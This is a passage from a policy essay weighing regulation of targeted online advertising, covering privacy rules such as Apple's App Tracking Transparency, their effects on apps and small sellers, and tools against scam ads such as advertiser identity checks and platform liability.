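Moradi and colleagues argue that regulation can be justified on economic as well as moral grounds. They describe two views of the market. In one, platforms match buyers with sellers, and everyone gains from less searching. In the other, a few platforms make sellers compete for the same people and keep most of the gains.

Their example is a firm that sells golf equipment. It once advertised in golf magazines, where it competed with other golf firms. Tracking lets it find golfers anywhere, but it also lets sellers of sports cars, Italian shoes and cooking classes find the same golfers. The firm then pays more to reach them, and the magazine loses its special access to golfers.

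As with AI tools, each firm may buy targeted ads mainly because its rivals do. In the experiment by Frick, Belo and Telang that the article cites, the seller paid the platform about 8.12% of an ad's profit, nearly twice the 4.35% that the platform had added. This result is consistent with that explanation, but it comes from a single seller's campaign.

Industry counters that limits on tracking would deprive free services of revenue. *Digital Platforms Implement Privacy Centric Policies* (Kesler, 2022) reports that losses after Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) were $10 billion in a year for Facebook and at least 15% to 20% for app developers. Estimates for websites vary widely. Google's own test found that publishers earned 52% less from users without tracking cookies, another study found 24% less, and a third found that cookies raised revenue by only about 4%.

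Even if the 52% figure is correct, a ban on tracking might reduce sites' ad revenue by less than that. Suppose advertisers have $100 to spend on 100 readers, half of whom allow tracking. If an untracked reader brings in 52% less, each tracked reader earns the site about $1.35 and each untracked reader about 65 cents. If nobody allows tracking and advertisers still spend $100, every reader earns the site $1, and the site loses nothing. But advertisers may spend less if their ads produce fewer sales. No study has observed a whole market without targeting, so the true loss could be anywhere from zero to 52%.

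Evidence on how privacy rules affect free services is mixed. After Europe's general privacy law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared. Moradi and colleagues reply that many of these had few users and no recent updates. Their reply is less convincing for new apps. The rate at which these arrived fell by 47%, and the number that became successful fell by a similar proportion. Children's YouTube channels also posted fewer videos after the site stopped targeting ads on them.

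ATT seems to have done less damage. Cheyre and colleagues' *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (2026) compares apps in Apple's store with those in Google's over 18 months. Moradi and colleagues report that the number of apps in Apple's store fell at first and then rose above its earlier level. Kesler's four-year study found that ATT raised the chance that an app had an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, or about one app in 1,400.

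The harm to small sellers is a stronger objection. *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency*, which draws on the study by Aridor and colleagues, argues that other ad networks were poor substitutes for Meta and that privacy measures by private companies can reduce competition. Moradi and colleagues interpret the same research more optimistically, stressing that many firms moved their spending and lost no revenue. Both can be right, because the average shop coped while small shops that depended on Meta did not.

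Moradi and colleagues show convincingly that the industry has not proved its case, but their evidence that limits on targeting help consumers is weaker. It comes mainly from the fraud study, the comparison of ads with search results, and the ad-blocker experiment, which had a high dropout rate. Acquisti also co-wrote the last two studies, and Cheyre co-wrote the last. A cautious regulator could reasonably restrict the most harmful uses of data now and wait for better evidence before banning targeted ads altogether.

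### Which tool reduces which harm

The table gives the likely effect of four tools on the five harms. The entries are judgments, because no experiment has compared the tools.

| Tool | Poor or overpriced purchases | Deception | Exploitation | Loss of privacy | Lost attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-made content | Little | Some | Little | None | None |
| Limits on targeting, including defaults | Unclear | Little | Large | Large | Little |
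| Identity checks on advertisers | Some | Large | Little | None | Little |
| Platform liability for scam ads | Some | Large | Little | None | Little |

Labels help when a picture misleads people because they take it for a photograph, but they don't show whether the jacket leaks. They also put honest firms at a disadvantage, because labelled ads got fewer clicks in the shampoo experiment and swindlers will leave the label off. People who get used to labels may trust an unlabelled fake more. Marks that the generator adds automatically avoid some of these problems, provided platforms check for them.

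Of the four tools, only limits on targeting address truthful ads shown to people they are likely to harm. For example, a rule could bar platforms from optimising betting or loan ads for predicted response, while leaving jacket ads alone. The betting company could still advertise beside football reports, but the platform could no longer seek out the man who gives in to betting ads at 1 a.m. Unlike ATT, such a narrow rule would cost small shops nothing. It would do little to stop buyers overpaying, because targeted ads probably suit them better than random ones.

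Identity checks make it more expensive for a swindler to return after a ban. Suppose a swindler takes $1,000 from each victim, pays $1.30 to show an ad a thousand times, and shows it 100,000 times before the platform closes the account. Each account costs $130, so the swindler breaks even with one victim for about every eight accounts. If passing a check with a borrowed or forged identity adds $200 per account, the swindler needs one victim for about every three. The jacket firm has to show its documents only once because it isn't banned. Taiwan has required platforms to verify advertisers and name them in the ads since 2024, and it fined Meta in 2025 over ads that lacked these details. AI makes forged documents cheaper, so the checks need to rely on something harder to fake, such as a bank account or a company register.

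Liability changes what a platform earns from a scam. Suppose a scammer finds one victim for every 400,000 times an ad is shown. The platform collects $520 and the victim loses $1,000. If the platform had to repay the victim, it would lose $480 instead, and it would no longer wait until it was 95% sure of fraud, as Meta did. But it might also turn away honest newcomers. If a new shop plans to spend $50 on ads and the platform sees a 6% chance of a $1,000 fraud, the expected repayment is $60. The platform would do better to refuse the shop, even though it is 94% likely to be honest.

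In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on payment rules that include limited platform liability. A platform that leaves up a fraud after learning of it will have to compensate banks that refund the victims. This protects newcomers, because the platform owes nothing until someone reports the ad. It also gives scammers time, and an operator who runs 2,000 variants may have replaced an ad before anyone reports it.

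American platforms have broader protection under Section 230, a 1996 law that generally shields them from liability for content that others supply, but not for content they help to create. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest proceed with a case against Meta over scam ads that used his likeness, partly because the parties disputed whether Meta's ad tools had contributed to the ads' content. Generative tools strengthen the argument that platforms help to create ads, because the tools can supply false claims themselves. Meta's software, for example, suggested the phrase "proven system" to a reporter for an investment that didn't exist.
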